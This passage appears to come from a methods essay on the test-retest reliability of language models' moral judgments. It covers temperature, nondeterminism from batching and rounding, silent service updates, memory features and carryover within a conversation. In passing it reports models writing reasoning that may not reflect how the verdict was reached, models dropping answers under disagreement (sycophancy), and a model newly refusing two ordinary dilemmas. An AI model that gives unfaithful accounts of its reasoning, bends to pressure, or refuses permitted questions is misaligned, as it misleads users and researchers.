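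At a temperature of zero, repeated answers are the same apart from small technical variation. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". The term is not strictly accurate, since the software no longer draws at random, but their warning is sound because a repeated answer does not show how close the model came to choosing a different one. In their experiment, three small open models each judged which of five answers was best for each of 55 questions, 100 times over. Reliability, measured by McDonald's omega, was 1 at a temperature of zero and between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.

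Omega did not fall steadily as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1. For one judge, on one set of questions, it rose from 0.66 to 0.71. Disagreement on a single choice between fixed options can only grow with temperature, so omega must reflect something besides disagreement. The judges' answers were also letters with no natural order, so the exact size of a correlation-based coefficient is hard to interpret. The same work also shows that a single draw depends heavily on chance, since agreement among the three judges at a temperature of 0.25 ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the 100 rounds, which differed only in their seed.

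### Does the spread express uncertainty about the question?

The weights and the prompt set the gap, and the temperature determines how strongly it affects the answers. There is some evidence that answers vary more when the decision is harder. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty gave the same judges an easier task, marking an answer as correct or incorrect with the right answer in front of them, omega rose to about 0.99. The judges also had fewer options in this task, which could itself have raised omega. Still, the result fits the kidney study, in which people's choices were least stable when they had almost no preference between the two patients.

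But a close decision doesn't necessarily mean doubt. Suppose 73% of the people who write about the trolley case online think it acceptable to turn the trolley, the other 27% think it wrong, and all of them are sure. A model that had learned to predict their text perfectly would give "Yes" a probability of 0.73. Its varying answers would then reflect disagreement among the writers rather than doubt. Later training as an assistant changes such probabilities, but we still can't tell from the final number what produced it.

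A model's stated uncertainty can also differ from how much its answers vary between draws. Suppose one model always answers that turning the trolley is probably acceptable and that it is 70% sure. In 70% of draws, a second model answers that turning the trolley is certainly acceptable, and in the other 30% that it is certainly wrong. The disagreement rate between two draws is zero for the first model and 42% for the second, although both could be described as 70% in favour.

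*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), a preprint on how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, treats variation across draws as an indirect estimate of a model's internal credence, or degree of belief. It proposes comparing this variation with the confidence the model reports, but has no data for that comparison. A close match across many questions would support inferring uncertainty from the variation. Without that evidence, the variation shows only how likely the model is to produce each answer under the chosen settings.

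The original story has the same gap. Lazarsfeld stipulates that Mr. Brown wavers because he is uncertain, but a man with a firm view who misheard the question 30% of the time could give the same series of answers.

### When the model reasons first

When a model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, the one-word formula describes only the last step, which may involve almost no chance. Most of the variation may then come from which line of reasoning the model takes. The overall probability of a yes is

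P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r),

where r stands for one possible line of reasoning and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose a model's reasoning can open in three ways, and the opening determines the verdict. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with the number of lives in 40% of draws and answers yes. It opens with the rights of the lone worker in 35% and with the bystander's duties in 25%, and answers no in both cases. At temperature T, the probability of each opening is proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

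| Temperature | Share of yes verdicts | Two draws disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 47% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 slightly raises the disagreement rate here, and at 0.2 it is still 47%, compared with 1.3% for the one-word verdict with a gap of 1. The most common verdict also changes. Most draws at a temperature of 1 end in no, but at zero every draw ends in yes, because the most likely opening leads to yes. A researcher can therefore no longer calculate the gap from the share of yes answers, or assume that the answer at zero is also the most common one at a temperature of 1. The experiment by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty cannot show whether real models behave this way, because their judges gave the letter before the explanation.

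The reasons a model writes need not be what produced its verdict. Lin cautions that such reasoning is itself generated text and may be fabricated rather than a faithful account of the process. If two draws give different reasons and different verdicts, the new reasons may or may not have changed the verdict, even if they make the second draw seem closer to Mr. Brown thinking the matter over again.

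Researchers who control the software can test part of this. They can keep one piece of reasoning fixed, redraw only the verdict many times, and do the same for other pieces. With a yes again counted as 1, the variance of the verdict then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of p(r)(1 − p(r)) + variance of p(r),

where p(r) is the probability of a yes after reasoning r. In the example at a temperature of 1, the total is 0.24 and all of it comes from the choice of reasoning.

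### Names for the same procedure

Lin distinguishes three kinds of reliability evidence for models. Test-retest reliability is consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, which Lin calls "the direct computational analogue of repeated administration". Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Parameter and version stability is consistency across settings such as temperature and across model updates. It has no counterpart in classical psychology.

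Lin nevertheless gives the repeated runs a different purpose from a human retest. A human retest usually assesses whether a trait is stable over time, such as the week between a person's two answers. For a model that keeps nothing between calls, the runs describe its response variance, the randomness in its answers to a given input. The two statements are compatible, since the researcher follows the same procedure with the person and the model but learns something different from each.

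Lin's practical advice, which also suits measuring randomness, is to run the whole questionnaire in separate sessions, either 5 to 100 times or until the average is precise enough, for example to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale with 95% confidence. That precision takes about 24 runs if the standard deviation between runs is 0.5, and about 96 if it is 1. A precise average doesn't show whether the model would give the same average next month.

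Stanford AIMS Lab is more guarded, calling sampling the closest analogue of test-retest error. It adds that this error is usually minimal for questions with two possible answers, because most models answer them deterministically. For a one-word answer, keeping the disagreement rate at or below 1% requires a gap between the two answers' logits of at least 5.3 times the temperature. A gap that large may be common for factual questions with a clear answer, but there is less reason to expect it for moral dilemmas that philosophers designed to be hard. The published rates for moral verdicts, given later, are a better guide than the lab's general remark.

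The Stanford textbook also shows a use for repeated draws that doesn't depend on the analogy with people. It divides the variation in benchmark scores into differences between models, differences between questions, a model's peculiar reaction to one question, and a residual. With one answer per question, nobody can separate the peculiar reaction from the residual. Suppose a model approves of the sacrifice in nine similar dilemmas and rejects it in the tenth. It may reject the sacrifice in that dilemma almost every time, or it may approve nine times in ten and have rejected it by chance. Ten more answers to the tenth dilemma would probably show which.

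*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, finds that nearly all widely used static benchmarks already rely on the classical model, in which a score is a true score plus random error. Under this approach, a language model's capability is its average performance over the questions. Drawing repeated answers to each question can show how large the random error is for that question, but it cannot show that the average measures the intended capability.

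Oliveira's preprint shows how high a test-retest coefficient can be when a model's output has almost no room to vary. It tested eight models on five sets of questions. Some of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B, ran deterministically on the testing platform and produced character-for-character identical output in 40 repetitions, giving a test-retest correlation of r = 1.00. The non-deterministic systems reached 0.929 over 120 repetitions. Oliveira calls this evidence "code-stability" and says it does not establish reliability across alternative forms of the test.

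The name is apt because a correlation of 1.00 between exact copies shows that the software repeats its computation, but the same model might still answer differently if someone changed a word in the prompt. Oliveira goes beyond what the name describes by citing r = 1.00 in the preprint to reject measurement noise as an explanation for the main finding. The result rules out random variation between runs in the deterministic systems, but not errors from the wording of the questions or from how the researcher scored the answers.

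Other researchers use different names for repeated draws. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the consistency of their 100 repetitions internal consistency reliability, a term psychologists normally use for agreement among different questions on one topic. Their repetitions all used the same question, so a high value cannot show that a model answers related questions consistently. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, has GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times each and calls the result within-judge stability, which it distinguishes from agreement between different judges. This name is the most literal of them and doesn't refer to a trait or to time.

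### Random response error alone

Resampling captures the counterpart of random response error in people. One comes from a random number generator and the other from human slips, but both average out over repetitions. For the one-word verdict with a gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, two single draws disagree 39% of the time. Two verdicts that are each the majority of nine draws disagree only about 12% of the time. Researchers who report instability therefore have to state how many draws make up one answer.

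When a person answers the same question again a week later, the second answer can be affected by a temporary state such as mood, a real change of view, or memory of the first answer. None of these affects a second sample from a fixed model snapshot. Neither method reveals errors caused by the question's wording, because both repeat the same wording.

Two draws can seem to disagree because the scorer classified similar texts differently. Researchers can measure this scorer error separately by giving the scorer the same answer several times, as *MÖVE* does with its judge.

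The closest human data come from experiments that asked people the same question more than once in one sitting, such as the slider experiment with psychology students and the second kidney experiment. Participants could remember something of their earlier answers, so they probably seemed more consistent than a brainwashed Mr. Brown would have.

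## Asking in a fresh session on another day

A fixed snapshot of a language model doesn't change between sessions the way a person might after sleeping badly, reading the news or arguing with a friend. When a researcher calls it through a plain API, the weights, the prompt and the settings determine the probability of each answer. None of these depends on the time since the last call, so if nothing else differs, asking in a fresh session a week later amounts to resampling.

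Retesting a fixed snapshot of a model on another day shows random response error but no transient error. Any further difference between the two days must come from a change outside the model.

Single pairs of answers are a poor way to detect such a change. Suppose the probability of a yes is p1 on the first day and p2 on the second. Two answers from different days then disagree with probability

p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1),

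which equals the average disagreement within a day plus (p1 − p2)². If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.70, two answers from the same day disagree 32% of the time on the first day and 42% on the second, or 37% on average. Answers from different days disagree 38% of the time. A ten-point drop in the share of yes answers thus adds only one percentage point to the disagreement rate. The drop is much easier to see in the shares themselves. With 400 answers on each day, the standard error of the difference between them is about three points.

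### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Identical requests often produce different text even at a temperature of zero, when the software no longer draws tokens at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why, starting with how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition therefore affects the total. In the lab's demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

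A model's scores come from many long sums, and the order of the additions can differ between two identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which can be larger at busy hours. The server would repeat its output exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other people send. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation, that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the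 same result every time.

The resulting differences are tiny, and at a temperature of zero they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software chose "know". In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have". The rest of the two texts could then diverge.

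*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post, reports that Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and received 80 different completions. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, all 1,000 completions were identical when the lab used slower software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A fixed seed does not replace such software, because it controls the random draws but not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

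### How much the answers vary

Answers from older commercial services varied a good deal between runs. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but to only 50% of college mathematics questions. The full text of its response was not identical in all ten runs for any of the mathematics questions.

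Agreement across ten runs is a stricter test than agreement between two. If every mathematics question had a second answer that appeared in 6.7% of runs, all ten runs would agree on half of the questions, but two runs would disagree on only about 12%. If half the questions always got the same answer and the rest were split evenly at random between two answers, two runs would disagree on about 25%. The models in this experiment are now several generations old, but one of its checks is still informative. When Atil and colleagues ran the small Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual methods for speeding it up, it gave the same output every time.

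Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at a temperature of zero in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons before answering, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, it was 1.71 points. Both figures are for calculations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The variation on these problems disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits. On a different mathematics test, the reasoning model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

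Reasoning models vary more because they write a longer text, which gives more chances for a near-tie between tokens. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between runs. A one-token answer would then change once in a thousand runs, but a 1,000-token text would contain at least one change 63% of the time. Many changes would be harmless, such as "have" for "know", but some could change the verdict.

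At higher temperatures, rounding adds very little to disagreement about a single word. In the example of "know" and "have", it moved the probability of "know" by 3.1 percentage points, which by the formula above adds only 0.1 percentage points to the disagreement rate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) nevertheless treats the problem as a general shift in token probabilities that may also affect performance at temperatures above zero. Over a long piece of reasoning, many small shifts could have a larger effect than the one calculated here for a single word.

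Tests of recent commercial services have found less variation than older tests did. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's programming interface and found only sparse differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions. The paper also lists other sources of variation. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a slight numerical difference can change which parts are used. Moving to another host of the same open model can also change the answers, because hosts may format the prompt differently or store the weights at a lower precision.

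### Dates, hidden instructions and silent updates

If a product's system prompt contains today's date, the prompt changes from day to day even if the user types the same words. Other hidden text can be far longer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what command-line programs for software developers add to a user's question. In its default configuration, Anthropic's program sent a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering, along with descriptions of 30 tools. Even with everything optional switched off, it added a few hundred characters. A company can revise this text in any update to the program, so the model's input can change when the user's question does not.

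The service around the weights can change as well. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. It does not rule out changes to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling software, and describes their effects as minor differences. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral dilemmas in June and August under the same identifier. With reasoning switched off, the measured effect of option order on the answers fell in size from 0.176 to 0.091. Measured inconsistency between "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" stayed at 0.273. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the reasoning the model wrote fell from 279 characters to none. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about a vet.

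Huang could not identify the cause of the change and calls it behavioural drift under an unchanged model identifier. The halved order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain. The program that sent the questions also added the date, so the input differed slightly between the two months. Still, a researcher who had tracked only the approve–oppose measure would have seen no change. Lin advises researchers to record the model version and date of every query, because an unannounced update can make a result impossible to replicate.

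Batching can differ from one request to the next and doesn't shift answers in a consistent direction, so it resembles a respondent's slip. A new routing rule or safety classifier may stay in place for months, which makes it more like a lasting change in the respondent. None of these sources behaves much like a mood, which affects one day's answers and then passes.

### Repeated moral dilemmas over days and weeks

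Huang also measured how often models give the same answer when asked a moral question again days or weeks later. Huang wrote two versions of a questionnaire about 20 dilemmas, including assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others. Some prompts were identical, character for character, in both versions, and Huang collected their answers at different times. Huang sent each question in a separate call with no system prompt, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning off.

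| Model | Time between collections | Pairs of answers | Pairs that disagreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 74 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 67 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3–14 days | 5,251 | 755 | 85.6% |

Luna changed its answers far more often than the Claude models did, although its interval was the shortest. Its own results don't suggest an effect of time either. Agreement was 85.7% for answers about 14 days apart and 82.5% for answers about three days apart. The second figure comes from only 126 pairs, so chance could easily account for the difference.

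Ordinary sampling could explain all three results. If each question had two possible answers, and the less likely one had the same probability on every question, sampling alone would produce these results with that probability at 1.3% for Haiku, 0.6% for Sonnet and 7.8% for Luna. Drift or changes in batching could also contribute, and two differing answers don't show which cause was responsible. Telling the causes apart would require repeated answers to the same prompts within one collection, as in the second kidney experiment.

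Other parts of Huang's data favour sampling as the main explanation. The models also rated the dilemmas on numerical scales, with several wordings and repetitions of each. Repetition accounted for between 0.8% and 4.5% of the variation in ratings for the Claude models with reasoning off, but 27.9% for Luna at a low reasoning setting, so Luna's answers vary considerably even within a single collection. Its average position on the dilemmas, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by only 0.001 between the two collections of repeated prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.026. A general drift towards one kind of verdict would have moved that average, although drifts in opposite directions on different dilemmas could have cancelled out.

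The agreement figures also include only prompts for which Huang had a readable answer from both collections. This excludes 19% of the repeated prompts for Haiku and Luna and 26% for Sonnet. If unclear replies are more common on questions where a model is close to evenly split, the figures overstate how repeatable its answers are.

Luna's disagreement rate of 14.4% is close to the 14% of dilemma judgments that people reversed after a week. As with the one-word verdict at a temperature of 0.4, this similarity isn't evidence that the model is as reliable as people.

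### Irrelevant text in place of a different day

A researcher who wants a model to have something like a different day has to create it, and one way is to put unrelated text before each question. For example, the researcher could put a cake recipe before every dilemma in the first round and a complaint about a late train before every dilemma in the second. Using the same text throughout a round matters because a person's mood also carries over from one question to the next. If each dilemma had its own introduction, the effect would be more like that of changing the question's wording.

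Huang's work offers some evidence that unrelated text can change moral answers, though Huang did not design it to simulate mood. An earlier set of answers from Gemini 3 Flash was collected through a command-line program that added a general instruction, tool descriptions and session information to the questions. The model's position on a dilemma differed from its position when asked directly by an average of 0.335 on the scale from −1 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards answering "no" also differed between the two methods, while GPT-5.5 barely changed on any of Huang's measures of bias.

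These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the added text, because Huang collected the two sets of answers at different times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Huang could estimate the effect of time alone. It accounted for most of the difference, and the remainder was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Smaller additions may not change the result. Huang also repeated questions to the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with what the paper calls salt, which in computing usually means arbitrary characters added to an input. The result stayed the same for 69% of the question wordings, but changing the wording itself had a large effect.

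Putting irrelevant text before a moral question adds the kind of variation that a fresh session lacks. People always come to a moral question after doing or thinking about something else, and users often ask a chatbot one in the middle of an unrelated conversation. An empty context may therefore be less typical than one containing, for example, a recipe. Researchers can also ask each question several times after each text, which lets them separate the effect of the text from random response error.

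The main objection is that the experimenter chooses how much variation to add. Suppose a model says yes to a dilemma 90% of the time after the recipe and 70% after the complaint. Two answers after the same text disagree 30% of the time, averaged over the two texts, and two answers after different texts disagree 34% of the time, so the simulated change of day adds four percentage points of disagreement. With two blander texts that lead to yes 82% and 78% of the time, it would add less than 0.2 points. Neither result is transient error in the sense that applies to people, because a person's moods vary over a week without the experimenter selecting them.

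Drawing the texts at random from real conversations would make the choice less arbitrary. The result would show how much a model's moral answers vary across the conversations people have with it, which is useful to know even if it is not a measure of mood. The researcher would still have to decide which users to sample and how much of each conversation to include.

Researchers also cannot easily guarantee that a text is irrelevant to the question. A story about a slow death, placed before a question on assisted dying, might put the model in something like a sombre mood, or it might give the model a reason to approve. In the second case, the researcher has changed the evidence, so a different answer is not necessarily an error.

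## Asking again when the first answer is remembered

A person who is asked the trolley question a second time usually remembers something of the first. Retesting a model in a fresh session is less like retesting a person because the model has no memory of the earlier exchange. A researcher can supply that memory by repeating the question in the same conversation or by using a product with a memory feature.

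### Memory in human retests

Someone may repeat her first answer because she remembers it, because her view hasn't changed, or by chance. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) tried to separate memory from the other two explanations, using a web survey that respondents took in a laboratory. At the end they repeated a question from the beginning, on average 127 questions and 20 minutes later. Respondents said whether they remembered their first answer and then tried to reproduce it, guessing if necessary. People who say they have forgotten are still right some of the time, because of stable views or luck, so the effect of memory can be estimated by how much more often people who say they remember are right. Overall, 60% reproduced their first answer, and the researchers estimated that 17% did so because of memory.

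Memory fades over longer intervals. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite an earlier experiment in which about 70% of respondents reproduced their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Their own respondents, members of a German online panel, tried to recall answers to questions about the environment after four months. Some succeeded, but a considerably smaller share than in studies that repeated a question within one survey. People who had chosen an extreme answer were more likely to remember it. If that also holds for moral dilemmas, memory would increase consistency most in cases such as the organ transplant, where most participants firmly rejected the act.

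To see how much memory can inflate a retest correlation, suppose that a respondent copies her first answer with probability m and otherwise answers as if she had never seen the question. If the correlation without memory would be R, the observed correlation is

r = m + (1 − m) × R.

Copying a fifth of the answers raises the correlation to 0.68 when R is 0.60, but only to 0.92 when R is 0.90.

McKelvie (1992), in *Does Memory Contaminate Test-Retest Reliability?*, tested whether remembering earlier answers inflates the retest correlation. The study gave 302 students the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of mental ability, twice over three weeks. The correlation was 0.872 for students given no special instructions for the second test, who reported recalling their earlier answers to 20–25% of the questions. It was not significantly different for students told to reason out the answers,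 students allowed to use reasoning or memory, or students given an alternate form. McKelvie concluded that consciously repeating answers did not seriously inflate the correlation.

That conclusion may not apply to moral dilemmas. By the formula above, copying 20–25% of the answers would have raised the correlation from 0.83 or 0.84 to 0.872. The experiment could hardly have detected such a small difference, since each of its five groups would have had only about 60 students if they were equal in size. A single dilemma is usually less reliable than a whole ability test, so the same amount of copying would distort its correlation more. Ability questions also have right answers, and people who work them out afresh tend to reach those answers again.

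### Three kinds of carryover

Carryover reaches a model through its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write its effect as a change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c). The first is the probability of answer y given only question x, and the second is its probability given the question and some accumulated text c. What c contains depends on how the first test carries over:

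1. **The same conversation.** The context contains the whole first exchange, word for word.
2. **The earlier answer in a new conversation.** A memory feature adds a passage from the first exchange, or a note about it.
3. **Facts about the user.** A memory feature adds information about the person asking, with or without the earlier answer.

Repeating a question to a language model in one conversation closely resembles what survey researchers call dependent interviewing. Unlike in an ordinary retest, the interviewer shows people their previous answer and asks whether the situation has changed. Rettig and Struminskaya explain that this can prevent people from reporting changes that never happened, but people may also accept the old answer without thinking and so report too few changes.

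A memory feature may lose part of the answer when carrying it into a new conversation. A short note might record that the user discussed the trolley problem and that turning the trolley seemed acceptable, but not whether that was the user's view or the model's. The next answer would then partly reflect agreement with the user.

Remembered facts about the user can also change the second answer. Suppose someone asks whether assisted dying is acceptable, mentions in another conversation that she is a hospice nurse, and asks again. If the software adds her job to the context, the second answer may differ even if the first has no influence on it. A person might also answer differently on learning who is asking. Geng and colleagues cite evidence that information a model infers about its user can shape its recommendations. Such a difference comes from a change in the question's context, so it would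 be wrong to attribute it to recall of the first answer. Whether it is an error depends on the question. A nurse and a patient may need different advice, but whether an act is permissible should arguably not depend on who asks.

### What the memory features store

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The features vary by plan and region. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, but the details ChatGPT takes from past chats can change over time.

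ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer, so the model may be given different material in two retests with memory switched on. Users can see some of that material under "Sources", though OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped a response. They can turn memory off in the settings or start a temporary chat. A temporary chat never creates memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Even then, OpenAI allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

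Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes, and the next conversation can use them immediately. Users on paid plans can also ask it to search past chats, which may return the full text of an earlier answer that a saved note may leave out. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, an announcement from August 2026, says that the feature previously summarised conversations after they ended. The older version updated its summary every 24 hours, so a retest after one hour could have come before the first answer was added to the summary, while a retest after two days would have come after.

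Memory is on by default for individual Claude users, and its default settings include their work but exclude topics such as health, politics and religious beliefs. The hospice nurse's job could reach a later conversation about assisted dying, but her religion should not. Users can pause or reset memory, but a separate setting controls whether Claude can search past chats, so a researcher who wants a clean retest has to turn off both. Asking the first question in an incognito chat also helps, because Claude doesn't save those chats to memory or find them in later searches.

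Gemini similarly combines saved information with past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to store a lasting instruction, such as a preference for vegetarian recipes, and how to switch personal context off. Google turned the past chats setting on by default when it introduced the feature, according to *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. The same announcement introduced temporary chats for conversations that users do not want to influence later ones.

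### How memory changes the disagreement rate

Suppose that a model says yes with probability p when it has no memory, so that two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Now let the first answer stand in the context. If the model repeats it with probability m and otherwise draws a new answer, the disagreement rate is

(1 − m) × 2p(1 − p).

Repeated answers always match the first, so disagreement can come only from the remaining share, 1 − m. If p is 0.80, the disagreement rate is 32% without memory, 16% when m is 0.5, and about 3% when m is 0.9. A memory feature puts the earlier answer in the context only some of the time. If it does so with probability q, then q × m replaces m. With q at 0.5 and m at 0.9, the rate is about 18%.

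Copying also makes further answers less informative. Suppose a researcher asks the same question ten times in one conversation, and the model copies its latest answer with probability 0.8. The ten answers then estimate p about as precisely as two independent draws.

But memory can also make a model less consistent. In human conversation, people often repeat a question because they doubt the answer, and a model has learned from text in which this happens. Let d be the probability that the model switches to the other answer because the question has come up again. The disagreement rate becomes

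(1 − m − d) × 2p(1 − p) + d.

If a model gives one of two answers 80% of the time in fresh sessions (p = 0.80), copies its remembered answer in 50% of retests (m = 0.5) and switches from it in 20% (d = 0.2), its second answer differs from its first about 30% of the time. The rate in fresh sessions is almost the same, at 32%. A researcher who compared only these two rates would conclude that memory had no effect, although 70% of the second answers came from copying or switching.

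The share of yes answers can reveal the switching. Copying alone leaves that share at 80% in the second round, but in this example switching lowers it to 68%. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) discusses a more general version of this check. A model's own answers contain no new evidence, so adding them to its context should not, on average, change its predictions. According to Madden, Falck and colleagues (2024) found a consistent drift in GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, especially over longer sequences. Those models are now old, and the tests did not concern moral verdicts. Madden advises researchers to draw answers independently and to keep a model's earlier outputs out of the prompt.

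### Experiments that show a model its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied whether a model could see its first answer while keeping the rest of the procedure nearly the same. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. A second prompt told the model it could change its answer, and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another model's advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden. The researchers had invented the other model, which let them choose its advice and its stated accuracy.

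| Advice in the second prompt | Changed when the first answer was hidden | Changed when the first answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagreed with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The 12% figure follows from the published averages across the three kinds of advice. Without advice, showing the first answer removed all disagreement, which corresponds to m = 1 in the formula. The 12% baseline includes ordinary sampling variation at temperature 1 and any effect of the altered prompt, so it isn't quite the rate of disagreement between two identical requests.

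The model did more than copy text. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. A moral dilemma rarely has such an obvious answer, so a model might be more likely to keep a planted verdict. Researchers could test this by planting a yes in half of the conversations and a no in the other half.

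Disagreement lowered the model's confidence more than it should have. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under the theorem. In this example, a drop that large would take the model's confidence to 37%, and its answer would change. So a model that looks stable when a researcher merely asks again can look very unstable when the second prompt expresses disagreement. These were factual questions, so the percentages do not directly apply to moral ones.

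*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) asks a model for a moral judgment about an image, then challenges that judgment in the same conversation. The paper argues that a model must commit to an answer before one can measure whether it abandons that answer under pressure. That is true, but a reversal after the challenge may also come from random variation in the model's answers. Repeating the question in the same conversation without disagreeing would show how often that happens, like the no-advice condition in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

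*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of prompt, which restates the model's initial analysis, adds a persuasive argument, and asks for an updated judgment. The model must also report whether its judgment changed. This makes the replies easy to count, but the model may report a change when the two verdicts are the same. Comparing the verdicts directly would avoid this problem. Asking about change may also imply that the researcher expects one.

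### Arguments and other questions in the conversation

Conversations usually contain more than a repeated question. Geng and colleagues asked models for their position, gave them a task that added text to the context, and asked again. The debates and attempts at persuasion lasted up to ten rounds and used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. The reading and web research tasks used 51 political questions. The table gives the share of positions that changed for the four models that did all the tasks.

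| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

These percentages include any disagreement that ordinary sampling would have produced. That disagreement must be small for GPT-5's political answers, since only 1.7% changed after research, but its answers to moral dilemmas may vary more. The researchers also chose cases on which different models often disagreed, so the percentages probably overstate how easily arguments change answers to less contested questions. The percentages also combine moral dilemmas with safety queries, and the models date from 2025.

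A model with a new argument in its context can show something like a person's real change of mind, even though its weights haven't changed. The change lasts only while the argument remains in the context. A memory feature can carry it into later conversations by saving a note. Deleting that note can undo the change, which has no equivalent in a person who has found an argument convincing.

Carryover can also occur without a repeated question, because earlier answers to other questions may influence a new one. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral decisions in healthcare, asked 19 model configurations its questions both in one continuing conversation and separately. When allocating care between two patients, the models chose random allocation 83% of the time in the continuing conversation and 64% of the time when each question stood alone. The paper concludes that the conversation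 format did not create the main patterns in its results, and random allocation was the most common choice in both formats. But a difference of 19 percentage points is large for anyone measuring consistency.

### Contamination or part of the respondent

Lin treats memory as contamination, which is one reason for the advice to avoid chat websites. Lin also warns that very high consistency between questions can mean a model is producing a coherent narrative instead of answering each question independently. Results from Kumaran and colleagues support this caution, because a model that never changes an answer it can see may still be almost evenly split between the two options.

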